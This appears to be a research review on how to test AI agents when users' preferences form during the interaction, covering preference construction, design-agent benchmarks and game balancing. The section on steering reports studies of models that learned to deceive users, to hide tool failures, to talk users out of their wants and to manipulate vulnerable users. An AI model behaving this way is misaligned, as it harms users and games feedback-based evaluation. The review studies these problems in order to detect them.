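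Test makers can instead revise the rubric between rounds, as long as they keep the old versions. They would record each change with a date and a reason, such as "replaced 'vivid' with 'restrained' after the second draft". Scoring every draft against both the first and last versions would show whether the agent overfit to the first request. However, a rubric revised after someone has seen a draft may come to describe that draft. The requester could guard against this by settling the final version before seeing the last draft.

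Some criteria can stay fixed. *π-Bench* uses ordinary code to check objective conditions, such as whether a file exists, and an LLM judge for open-ended content. The essay's criteria could be split in a similar way, with a program checking the 600-word length in every round and the writer deciding as late as possible what "restrained" means.

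## How can a test tell finding a preference from planting one?

The essay writer who replaced "vivid" with "restrained" may have learned something from the overwrought draft, or the agent may have talked the writer into the change, perhaps because restrained prose is easier for the agent to produce. When preferences form during a conversation, an agent can raise its score by steering the user towards something it can easily deliver.

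In the café website example, the polished draft met four of the owner's ten settled requirements, so it scored 40%. Suppose the agent persuades the owner that the other six don't matter, without changing the page. The same page now meets four requirements out of four and scores 100%, more than the 90% scored by the page another agent rebuilt. The owner may be delighted, so a satisfaction rating wouldn't reveal the problem. But the six requirements may really have been unimportant, in which case the agent helped the owner.

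### How presentation changes what people want

An agent can steer someone without lying. Slovic describes an experiment about two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled in whatever figure would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic attributes this difference to people leaning on the most important feature when they choose, but having to weigh the features against each other when they fill in a number. An agent could therefore favour the more expensive programme by asking people to choose, or the cheaper one by asking for a number, and either question would sound fair.

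Irrelevant numbers can also have a large effect on what people say they would pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, so they knew which they preferred even though they didn't know how much either was worth to them.

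In a second experiment, 132 people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents. The gap didn't close over nine rounds, even though everyone had heard the noise. Within each group, people asked for more money for longer noises. A test that checked only whether a user's answers were consistent could not have distinguished these prices from ones people already had in mind before the experiment.

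Early suggestions can also continue to influence people after they hear later ones. Ariely and colleagues played three noises to 44 people and suggested a payment with each, either rising from 10 to 50 to 90 cents or falling in the reverse order. By the third noise, both groups had considered the same three amounts, but those who started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents, while those who started with 10 cents asked for 45. If drafts work the same way, an agent's first draft could influence the final goal more than any later one.

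Pricing a noise is a strange task, though, and people's opinions of an essay may be harder to sway. In another of the experiments, the suggested payment changed people's price for the noise but not where they ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus. Comparisons between options may therefore be harder to manipulate than ratings out of ten.

An agent can still manipulate a user's choice through the options it shows. An option is asymmetrically dominated if it is clearly worse than one of its rivals but not clearly worse than the other. Adding such an option tends to draw people to the rival that beats it. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reports two experiments in which this effect carried over to a later choice. An agent could exploit the effect by showing the café owner the layout the agent favours, a slightly worse copy of it, and a different layout.

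### Agents that learn to steer

An agent might learn to steer users' preferences without anyone intending it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to earn approval from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users reacted badly to news of the error, so the model learned to avoid mentioning it. Sometimes it lied that the booking had succeeded. Other times it tried to make the user stop wanting the ticket, for example by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in this weather. If the user agreed to stay home, there would be no unmet preference for a test to count.

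In conversations resembling therapy, the model also learned to be selective. It encouraged harmful behaviour in users whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on it, even when only 2% of users were like this, and treated everyone else properly. A small human trial could easily miss this. If 2% of people are vulnerable, a group of 25 has a 60% chance of including none of them (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60), and a test would need about 150 people for a 95% chance of including at least one. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

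Williams and colleagues designed these situations to reward manipulation, and their model is now very old. Their results show that training on user approval can produce steering, but not how often current agents do it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real use. It examined feedback on Anthropic's Claude.ai and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations were relatively rare, and some of those users may simply have wanted to defer to the model. But their approval was poor evidence that the conversation had served them well. An automatic grader might not do better, since a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

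*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. It cites an experiment in which agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. In elicitation, it matters whether the objective is hidden. If an agent tells the café owner that it can't build an animated banner, and the owner decides to do without one, the agent has changed the owner's mind honestly. If the agent hides this limitation and says that customers hate banners, it has manipulated the owner, even if the final page is identical.

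### Which version of the user should judge?

A test could ask whether the agent's influence was good for the user, but the answer may depend on when the user is asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob dislikes them, and seeing one is worth −100 to him. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further one is then worth +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original view. Suppose showing him nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob, and the system acts three times.

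| Whose preferences count | Conspiracy theories every time | Nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will convert him if it has at least three turns, because his later approval outweighs his initial dislike. If only his final view counts, one turn is enough, though the original Bob would object in both cases.

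Elicitation tests must also choose whether to score work against the user's opening request or the goal the user settles on. Scoring against the opening request penalises an agent that helps someone learn what they want. Scoring against the settled goal avoids this, but the agent has had the whole conversation to influence what the user wants.

The numbers aren't enough to determine which Bob is right. If the system played him opera, which he disliked at first and came to love, the table could be the same, but few people would call him a victim. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable. They compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

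One of their own proposals is to allow only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI system. For Bob, this rules out the conspiracy theories, but also the opera. For the café owner, it is too permissive. Both the original owner and the persuaded one would prefer the polished page to no website, so the agent that talked the owner out of six requirements would pass. An agent can therefore follow the rule and still do much less for people than it could have.

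### Is there anything to find?

Researchers also disagree about whether people have preferences for an agent to find. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on this dispute, summarises the critic Simonson's argument that they often do. On this view, people have many inherent preferences, some dormant until something brings them out, and experiments have exaggerated how far people construct preferences because researchers chose less realistic methods that were likely to produce an effect. The students who agreed about the keyboard and the trackball fit this account well.

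The opposing view is that users may have no preference to find before the interaction. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If people can be unsure of that, they could easily have no prior view of the right tone for an essay.

These views imply different ways of scoring. If the essay writer was always disposed to like restraint, there is a correct answer, and an agent that leaves the writer happy with a funny essay has missed it. Two good agents should lead the same writer to roughly the same outcome. But if the writer had no such disposition, the funny essay and the restrained one could be equally good outcomes, and an evaluator can only judge whether the writer reached a decision in a reasonable way.

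In DiscoverLLM, Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the disposition exists. Their simulated users have "latent but unformed" intentions, so the agent can bring out only what they were already inclined to want. The researchers acknowledge that real users may start with no direction at all, which would give the agent more influence over what they come to want. Saracay and colleagues write about constructing preferences, but their simulated shopper also has a fixed target item. If the real customer bought a cotton sweater, the simulated shopper would realise that they wanted cotton even after the agent explained very well why wool is better.

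Steering therefore can't create a false preference in either simulator, so their scores are hard to inflate this way, but a high score also doesn't show whether the agent would steer a real person. In Kim and colleagues' human study, some people said that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs". They might have said the same if the model had given them the idea and they had adopted it as their own.

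The two views are partly compatible. *Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, argues that people can construct preferences that are nevertheless stable, and that it is unclear what makes a preference "inherent". One project can also involve both existing and constructed preferences. The essay's 600-word limit was set before the conversation and belongs on an answer key, but the preference for its exact tone may have formed during the conversation.

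### A building code for preferences

When a test has no answer key for a preference, it can check how the person arrived at it. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the measurer helps to build the values instead of uncovering them. The paper identifies faults that can occur during construction and proposes a "building code" of guidelines for avoiding them.

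People may solve the wrong problem, using options or objectives that they wouldn't consider most important on reflection, a fault described in a passage that Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote. To guard against this, an evaluator could ask the café owner what the website is for before the agent shows any designs. If the owner says it should help older customers phone the café, and later approves a page with tiny text and no phone number, the evaluator should ask why.

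Another precaution is to make trade-offs explicit. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) proposed this in *Valuing Environmental Resources* because they thought it unrealistic for surveys to ask people what they would pay for an environmental improvement. They drew on multi-attribute utility theory, in which people typically rate each option on several objectives, decide how much each objective matters, and combine the results. The café owner could decide how many seconds of loading time a photo gallery is worth, instead of giving the whole page a mark out of ten.

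The road safety experiment suggests asking about such trade-offs in two ways. The owner could choose between a fast page without a gallery and a slow page with one, and separately state the longest delay they would accept for the gallery. If the answers conflict, the owner should resolve the conflict before either answer goes into the final rubric. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* tested a more elaborate version, in which two managers of oyster habitats practised the methods on a familiar decision before using them on the real one. Their answers appeared free of the bias found in the road safety experiment, but two people are far too few to show that the procedure works reliably.

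Payne and colleagues add that the code should depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. If a shop is trying to predict what customers will buy, removing every influence they would meet in the shop could make the prediction worse. If an agent is helping someone design a website they will use for years, careful reflection is more valuable. So an agent that is good at predicting a user's quick choices may be poor at helping them make considered ones.

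### Tests for steering

The simplest test is to ask users what they think before and after talking to the agent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses this change in belief to evaluate an interface that shows users an agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The measure makes sense when users start with an opinion, but a user who hasn't formed a preference will go from "I don't know" to a definite wish whether the agent found the preference or planted it. To detect steering, a test must compare that wish with what the same user, or a similar one, would have wanted without the steering.

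One such comparison changes the order in which people see the options. Saracay and colleagues do part of this by showing the simulated shopper the final recommendations in random order. This prevents the agent from gaining by putting its favourite first, but the agent still controls what the shopper sees during the conversation. In a fuller test, so far only proposed for agents, the agent would prepare several drafts and the test software would choose which one each user sees first. If writers who saw the cold draft first ended up wanting different essays from those who saw the emotional one first, their goals would partly reflect chance. That would show that the writers could be influenced, but not that the agent had exploited this. Shuffling also can't reveal the effect of a draft the agent chose not to make.

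Researchers can also randomly assign comparable users to different agents and compare what they end up wanting. If 60% of café owners who work with agent A settle on a dark background, and only 20% of those who work with agent B do, then the agent determined the choice of background for at least 40% of owners. By the usual approximation, about 20 owners per agent would be enough to detect that difference, though a difference between 35% and 25% would take about 325. But the result wouldn't show whether A talked people into dark backgrounds or B failed to show them any. Similar percentages wouldn't rule out steering either, because both agents might steer people in the same direction.

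Researchers have already compared people in this way in experiments where they controlled the agent's motive. In two randomised experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people browsed a real catalogue of e-books and picked one to keep. Some used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. Others used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first and was instructed either to describe them neutrally or to persuade people to choose them. Comparing the two chatbot versions separates the effect of persuasion from that of position.

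Elicitation tests could copy this design by varying what the agent can easily deliver. The agent would have a finished dark template in half the conversations and a finished light one in the other half. If owners tended to want whichever template the agent had, it would be steering them towards what it could easily deliver. Another group could work without an agent, since Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. That group's preferences shouldn't be treated as the correct answers, however, because a good agent should also lead people to want things they wouldn't have thought of alone.

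Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 75 people to three models. The participants agreed to the public release of their conversations, so other researchers could compare what the three groups came to want. With so few people writing on a range of topics, the comparison would reveal only very large differences.

Testing again after a delay would help to identify preferences that depend on the agent's presence. A week later, users could judge their essay again alongside essays that other agents wrote from the same request, without knowing which was which. This would be a switching test that gives the persuasion time to wear off. The elicitation benchmarks don't do this yet, since their scoring ends with the conversation or task. If people changed their minds much more often after using one agent than another, that would be good evidence against that agent. The test would work on Bob, who dislikes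 conspiracy theories again once the system stops showing them. But a preference that lasts isn't necessarily one the person had before, because the effect of a dominated option can also carry over to later choices.

Finally, a test could give users a record of what the agent showed them, what it left out and what it stood to gain, then ask whether they endorse both the goal and the way they reached it. This too is mostly a proposal, although the interface that exposes manipulative tactics is a step towards it. The café owner might still like the polished page but object on learning that the agent had argued against listing a phone number because its template had no room for one.

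People aren't very good judges of such processes, though. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI system better through choices than through written prompts, and that as few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as a prompt did. Yet the participants often picked the less accurate method. A user whom the agent has persuaded may also approve of how it did so, as the converted Bob would. Test makers could reduce this problem by asking users, before the conversation, which kinds of influence they would accept. A user might accept being shown unfamiliar options, for example, but not being told invented claims about what customers like. Users could still change their minds during the conversation, but the agent would be judged by the rules they set beforehand.

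## Can tests of interface design capture rounds of reaction?

Most clients would accept an agent that shows them unfamiliar options, as interface designers routinely do. Designers make several versions of a screen, watch how people react, and redraw it. Most tests of AI design agents leave out these reactions, and the tests that include them are small or use a simulated client.

### Why designers make several drafts

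A designer who gets feedback on a single draft may keep improving it when a different idea would have worked better. *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the timing of feedback matters. In the study, 33 people, none of them professional designers, each created a banner advertisement for a student-run design magazine. Everyone made five prototypes and a final version, with the same amount of time and the same number of critiques. The 17 people in the serial group received a critique after every prototype. The 16 in the parallel group made three prototypes before receiving critiques of all three, then made two more and received critiques of both.

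The final advertisements ran on the social network MySpace for 15 days. In the first five days, each group's advertisements appeared about 80,000 times, and the parallel group's received 44 clicks to the serial group's 26. Seven magazine editors and advertising professionals, who didn't know which group had made each advertisement, gave the parallel group an average score of 24.4 out of 50 and the serial group 21.7. The parallel group's prototypes were also more varied. Eight people in the serial group and none in the parallel group described the feedback as negative.

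These differences are modest. Over the whole campaign, the parallel group got 445 clicks per million appearances and the serial group got 398. Dow and colleagues found this gap statistically significant in an analysis that included participants' creativity scores, but it would not be significant in a simple comparison of click totals. Still, the experiment suggests that the same number of drafts and comments can produce different results depending on when the comments arrive. An agent test that allows one draft per round makes every agent work in the serial order.

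Showing the user only one draft per round may also make their feedback too polite. Dow and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people held back harsh criticism when they saw a single prototype and were more critical when they saw several.

The content of the comments matters too. In a follow-up with 30 people, advertisements got 203 clicks if their makers had received relevant comments, 179 if they had received none, and 157 if they had received comments picked at random. Each group's advertisements were shown about 49,500 times. Experts rated the random-comment advertisements slightly above the no-comment ones, so it isn't clear that random comments did harm. But a simulated client who makes generic remarks is unlikely to be a good test of how an agent uses feedback.

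### Tests of a finished design

The simplest way to evaluate a design agent is to give it a complete brief and judge what it produces. In November 2026, *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues) did this with 84 jobs in Figma, a popular program for designing interfaces. Professional designers, with help from AI, based each brief on a publicly posted design. They specified the screens, content, functions, colours and images but left out the original layout. For a burger-ordering app called Foodgo, for example, the product page has to show the price, the portion and a spice level from mild to hot, but the agent decides where to put them. The agents had to deliver an average of 9.3 screens per job in an editable file.

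Three AI models graded the designs on 22 criteria, such as whether important actions were easy to find. Separately, professional designers compared pairs of designs without knowing which models had made them. The table's last column shows the part of the criteria score that covers the naming and organisation of layers in the file.

| Model | Comparisons won | Criteria score | File organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
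| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.0% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 85.7% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.2% | 81.9% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.0% | 81.6% | 66.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.5% | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 48.8% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| SenseNova 6.8 Flash | 47.9% | 76.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.8% | 79.1% | 71.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 46.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.3% | 68.9% | 59.2% |
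| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |

The AI graders and the designers ranked 48 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order, disagreed on six, and the designers had the remaining pair tied. All six disagreements were among the five models in the middle, whose win rates were within three points of each other. The win rates are consistent with 432 comparisons per model, which would give a margin of error of about five points, so the designers' order for those five may be due to chance. On individual pairs of designs, the graders agreed with the designers 76.6% of the time, compared with 65.6% when they gave an overall score without criteria.

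Two of the three graders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also contestants. The designers' votes are a useful check on any resulting bias, and the designers put Opus first by a wider margin than the graders did.

File organisation is worth only 4 of the 53 points, but it could matter a lot in later rounds. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Opus for layout but mostly placed items at fixed positions. Opus made more use of reusable components and Figma's auto-layout feature, which adjusts spacing when something changes. If a client asked for larger headings, Astra's file would probably need more repair.

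Preference leaderboards also judge finished work. Huang and colleagues describe two of them. UI-Bench has experts compare websites without knowing which tool made them, and Design Arena collects preferences about websites, mobile apps, presentations and 3D objects. Design Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another. If the ratings are *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that A wins is

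P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>) / 400))

On FigmaEval's version of this scale, Opus has a rating of 1220 and Astra has 1138, so designers should prefer Opus in about 62% of direct comparisons.

An agent tested with a fixed brief or a single vote never has to respond to anyone's reaction to its work. FigmaEval's agents could take screenshots of their own work and fix what they saw, but their instructions called the job an "unattended session" and told them to continue without waiting for a human answer. The brief was also written after the original design was finished, so if Foodgo's designers added the spice scale only after test users ordered something too hot, the agents were given that requirement without having to discover it. An agent could therefore lead all of these rankings and still be unable to help a client who says that a page feels "a bit cold".

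### A partner who can see the answer

ColBench, a benchmark introduced in *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, March 2025), adds a simulated client who reacts to drafts. The agent gets a general description of a web page that leaves out details such as the layout and colours. In each of up to ten rounds, it can write a page of about 100 lines of code, which a browser displays. A vision-language model playing the client compares this page with a finished reference page that the agent can't see, then describes the differences.

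The score is the similarity between the agent's last page and the reference. A model called CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The reference gives the simulated client a definite basis for feedback and makes scoring practical for training. ColBench has 10,000 design tasks for practice and 500 for testing, and it also includes programming tasks. On both kinds of task, a training method that rewarded useful individual turns raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over the best alternatives. With this method, the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched GPT-4o, though both models date from 2024.

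However, the reference page is a fixed answer key, so the simulated client can't come to prefer a better design. The comments also describe differences from the reference directly, so the agent needs little insight to interpret them. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the result, but they accept the reference because it makes the test more reliable.

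*InfoPO* (2026), a later training study, kept ColBench's programming tasks but dropped its web-page design tasks because comparing the pages required a vision-language model.

More recent benchmarks test how an interface behaves as well as how it looks. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) starts with a vague request for a website and gives the agent feedback over several rounds, based on how the site works in a browser. It checks basic requirements first and stops when something fails, so that the feedback addresses the cause of a problem rather than its consequences. The eight models' pass rates differed by more than 30 percentage points, and some models were much better than others at using feedback to fix errors. *FronTalk* (2026) gives feedback in words or pictures and reports how often the agent loses or overwrites earlier features (the forgetting rate). *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) has agents change an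 existing interface in response to a series of requests.

### Scoring each round with only the earlier feedback

Real designers can react without a reference page. In *GUIDE* (September 2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues had 12 interface practitioners steer a system that generates app screens on demand. In each round, a designer described a screen, such as a profile page for a fitness app, and the system made eight versions. The designer picked one and edited it. The system then added the edited screen to its examples, revised its written style guide, and updated a scoring model that predicts whether the designer will think a screen fits the app. Each designer completed four rounds for each of two apps.

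The scoring model represents every screen as a list of numbers and compares it with a target, using the same cosine measure as ColBench. The target starts as the average of the app's existing screens. After each choice, the model takes the difference between the chosen screen and the average rejected one, discards the part that points in the same direction as the target, and adds the rest to the target.

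A simplified example with two numbers per screen shows why a choice should be scored before the target is updated. Suppose the target is (1, 0), and the designer chooses a screen at (0.8, 0.6) over one at (0.8, −0.6). Both have a similarity of 0.8 to the target, so the model could not predict which one the designer would choose. Adding the difference between the screens, (0, 1.2), makes the new target point in the direction of (1, 1.2). The chosen screen now has a similarity of 0.97 and the rejected one has 0.05. An evaluator who scored the choice at this point would count it as a confident, correct prediction, even though the update had already used the designer's choice.

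Lee and colleagues avoid this with a sequential protocol, in which the model ranks each round's candidates using only feedback from earlier rounds. Accuracy is how often the model ranks the chosen screen above a rejected one, so guessing would score 50%. The model's accuracy improved as feedback accumulated, reaching 64.7% by the final round.

Each round of the sequential protocol uses a different screen, so accuracy may have improved because the last screen was easier. To check this, Lee and colleagues also tested every round's model on the same set of choices, from rounds two to four. Accuracy still improved, but only to 59.6%. This test controls for difficulty but brings back some of the original problem, because the later models had already learned from some of the choices in the set. Researchers could avoid both problems by randomising the order of the screens for each designer while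 keeping the sequential protocol.

To improve on the common set of choices, the model needed feedback on what the designers had rejected. When it only added each finished screen to its average, it eventually did worse than a model with no feedback.

At the end of each session, the designers compared screens from the original generator with screens from the one they had steered, without knowing which was which. They preferred the steered version in 61.5% of 239 decisions. Eight of the 12 designers favoured it overall, one favoured the original and three were evenly split. So alignment improved, but the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the designers' choices and edits, and how much from having four more example screens.

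Designers also steered the same generator in different directions. Starting from the same learning app, one ended up with a lighter theme and another with a dark green header. If each designer had also judged the other's version, the results would have shown whether the generator had learned personal taste or just improved in general.

The designers' aims weren't entirely fixed. Some said the generated versions gave them ideas they hadn't considered, and six wanted to combine parts of several versions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a designer's idea of what fits might change during the process. Sequential scoring can't distinguish such a change from a model's failure to learn. If a designer likes light themes for three rounds and then sees a dark one they prefer, a model that had perfectly learned their earlier taste would get the fourth round wrong.

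The choices also reflected more than taste, as one designer preferred versions in which the difficult parts were already right because the rest would be quick to fix. A test could include separate questions about which version is closest to what designers want and which they would rather start from.

### What designers can say with a pencil

GUIDE learned from choices and edits, while most benchmarks give agents feedback in words. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of giving feedback. In the study, 21 designers reviewed AI-generated screens for about ten minutes with each method. They made 1,460 annotations, 1,063 of which were just choices between two screens.

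To check the quality of the feedback, the researchers turned each annotation into a pair of screens, with one labeled as better based on the designer's feedback. For written comments and sketches (comments attached to marked areas of the screen), a language model made the improved version. Six of the researchers then picked the better screen without knowing the designer's preference. The team then trained Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a 2024 model, on each kind of feedback.

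| Feedback | Annotations | Researchers agreed with designer | Designs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two screens | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worse |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% | No better |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | Better |

The designers agreed on their choices no more often than chance would predict. They may not have been careless, since the researchers had already filtered out the worst screens, leaving pairs that were hard to tell apart. It is easier to agree that an edited screen is better than the original. Still, the choices were also less useful for training, where 1,063 of them helped less than 181 sketches. Sketches tended to produce specific instructions, such as "make this text larger", while written comments were more often general complaints, such as poor information hierarchy, that a language model may be unable to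 fix.

With feedback from the sketches, a newer model, Qwen3-Coder, produced designs that the judges preferred to those of the much larger GPT-5 (2025). The judges were the same six researchers, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The designers estimated that they spent 33% of their working time on tasks like editing, 26% each on tasks like commenting and sketching, and 9% on tasks like ranking. Preference leaderboards rely on ranking, the kind of feedback that designers give least often and that the model learned least from in this study.

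People also reveal problems they don't report. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (October 2026), Li, Ge and colleagues recorded 24 people using 200 AI-generated websites. The users wrote 341 critiques. From 355 recordings of the same sessions, Gemini 3.8 identified 585 problems, including moments when users seemed confused. The researchers also collected critiques from an AI agent that used the sites and another that only read their code.

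A coding agent revised the sites in response to each set of critiques. Li, Ge and colleagues then edited the record of how each original site was made so that the model appeared to have written the improved version from the start, and trained the model on it. The table shows how many of 184 tasks an AI agent could complete on new websites made by the trained models.

| Source of critiques | Qwen 3.8 27B | Inkling Small |
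|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| Reading the code | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| Users' written comments | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| An AI agent using the site | 89.7% | 82.6% |
| Recordings of users | 90.8% | 84.8% |

Recordings also came first when people compared the new websites, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so this could be chance. The recordings also produced more critiques than the written comments, so their advantage may come from quantity as well as quality. Reading the code gave the best results when the agent repaired existing websites, with 97% of tasks completed on Qwen's repaired sites and 86% on Inkling's. However, training on those repairs didn't help either model make better new websites.

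Both training studies used people's reactions to improve the model's first drafts, but neither tested whether the model could respond to a reaction during a conversation. A model could learn from thousands of sketches that headings should be larger and still fail to make one smaller when a client asks.

### Synthetic users who look at screens

Recording people is expensive, so some researchers simulate their opinions of interfaces. In *PerceptUI* (June 2026), Bougie, Ye and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions about a screenshot as a particular person would. GPT-5.5 explained why the person might have chosen each answer in the training data over the alternatives, and the small model learned to produce both the explanation and the answer.

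One test used 300 pairs of designs that companies had already compared in A/B tests, which show different versions to different visitors and measure what they do. The model had to pick the version that had worked better. GPT-5 was right 89.8% of the time when the winner was the second image but only 33.9% when it was the first, because it tended to pick the second image. PerceptUI was right 86.4% of the time when the winner was second and 62.1% when it was first. It picked the winner in both orders for only 44.3% of pairs, compared with 31.1% for GPT-5 and 25% for random guessing. A model used to compare designs should therefore be given each pair in both orders.

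PerceptUI did worse than designers at explaining what was wrong with a screen. When they critiqued mobile apps, human designers scored 0.75 for comment quality, PerceptUI 0.54 and GPT-5 0.37. Designers and PerceptUI made a similar number of comments (17 and 16), so the designers didn't score higher by writing more. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the strongest current models may have narrowed the gap. But a simulated client that misses what a designer would notice can't fairly test an agent that is supposed to respond to criticism, which adds to the general doubts about simulated users.

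PerceptUI also judges static screenshots. Bougie and colleagues point out that this misses problems with navigation, slow responses and recovery from errors, which appear only when somebody uses the interface. A further limitation for emergent goals is that the synthetic user judges each screen separately, with no memory of earlier drafts, so seeing a bold design in the first round can't change its preferences in the third.

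### After the design is released

Tests now cover the quality of finished screens, the organisation of design files, and how well agents follow feedback towards a fixed target. Only small trials, such as GUIDE's 35-minute sessions, have tested learning from a designer's changing reactions. None of these tests releases an agent's interface to the public and lets the agent revise it in response to what people do.

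Expert opinion is a poor substitute for this. In the banner experiment, experts' ratings didn't predict clicks. Experts ranked one advertisement 32nd out of 33, but it had the fourth-highest click rate, even though it didn't mention the magazine. The experts may well have been right to rank it low, since people who click on an advertisement without knowing what it is for may not be the readers the magazine wants.

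Measuring behaviour therefore isn't enough to determine what a good interface is. Randy Au, who has measured user experience for a decade, argues in *You can't hill climb your way to "good experience"* (2026) that no usability metric he has encountered is always better when it goes up. People may spend longer on an improved page because they are getting more out of it, and designers sometimes want to slow them down. A page could also win an A/B test by pressuring visitors, and Bougie and colleagues warn that simulated users could help people design interfaces for persuasion instead of usability.

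Au also observes that an interface may become clear only after several changes that do little on their own. If so, an agent could make the right change in each of four rounds and produce no visible improvement until the last. A test that rewarded progress in every round would favour an agent that made small, safe improvements to the wrong design.

AI agents are a doubtful substitute for visitors as well. Au points out that they often complete website tasks more successfully than people do, partly because they read all the text. An agent may therefore find a phone number in the small print that most of the café's older customers would miss. This is a reason for caution about the task-completion scores from the recordings study, in which an AI agent attempted the tasks.

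A release test would be feasible for a busy website. Suppose 10% of visitors phone the café after seeing one agent's page and 8% do after seeing another's. By the same approximation used for comparing agents in human trials, the test would need about 3,200 visitors per page to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 visitors a day, the test would take about two months, and the agents would have completed only one round.

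## Can game balancing be tested without players?

Balancing a game means adjusting its rules and numbers, such as a unit's health or a weapon's price, so that no side or strategy is strong enough to make the others pointless. This seems easy to automate because software can play a game thousands of times before anyone buys it. The usual automatic measure is the win rate. If two equally skilled sides each win half their games, neither has an unfair advantage.

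Even win rates are only a stand-in for what a designer wants. *GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes a request about a racing game with six cars. One, the Ghost X, has nearly the best speed, acceleration and handling, so there is no reason to drive anything else. If everyone picks it, every race is fair, so players' win rates would not reveal the problem. Comparing the cars' win rates would, but six identical cars would pass the same check, and the request is for each car to have a clear strength and a clear weakness.

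In an invented example, a designer asks an agent to balance a board game in which raiders attack a farming village. The agent makes two versions, and the raiders win 50 of 100 test games in each. In the first, early attacks always fail, so both sides stockpile grain and count points at the end. In the second, the raiders can win early by burning the granary, and the villagers can win by surviving long enough to finish a wall. Players find the first version tedious. The designer, who had asked only for fairness, learns that variety matters too, and would now choose a varied game that the raiders win 54% of the time over a tedious one that they win half the time.

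In this example, both the players and the designer give feedback. The players know how the game feels, and the designer decides what kind of game it should be. They can disagree, as when players love flying raiders in a game the designer wants to keep historically accurate.

### Evening out the win rates

In *RuleSmith* (2026), first published in February, language models play a strategy game and an optimiser changes its rules. The game, CivMini, takes place on a 7×7 grid. The Empire has farmers and soldiers, while the Nomads have cavalry that move twice as far. The optimiser can change 12 numbers, including each side's damage, health and unit costs, which gives about 19 billion possible sets of rules. It works in a loop:

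1. The optimiser proposes values for the 12 numbers. Its first ten proposals are random.
2. Two copies of a small language model, InternVL3.5, play 16 to 64 games under those rules. On each turn, the model reads relevant rules, the state of the board, some strategy advice and its legal moves, then chooses an action for every unit. The game program checks that the actions are legal.
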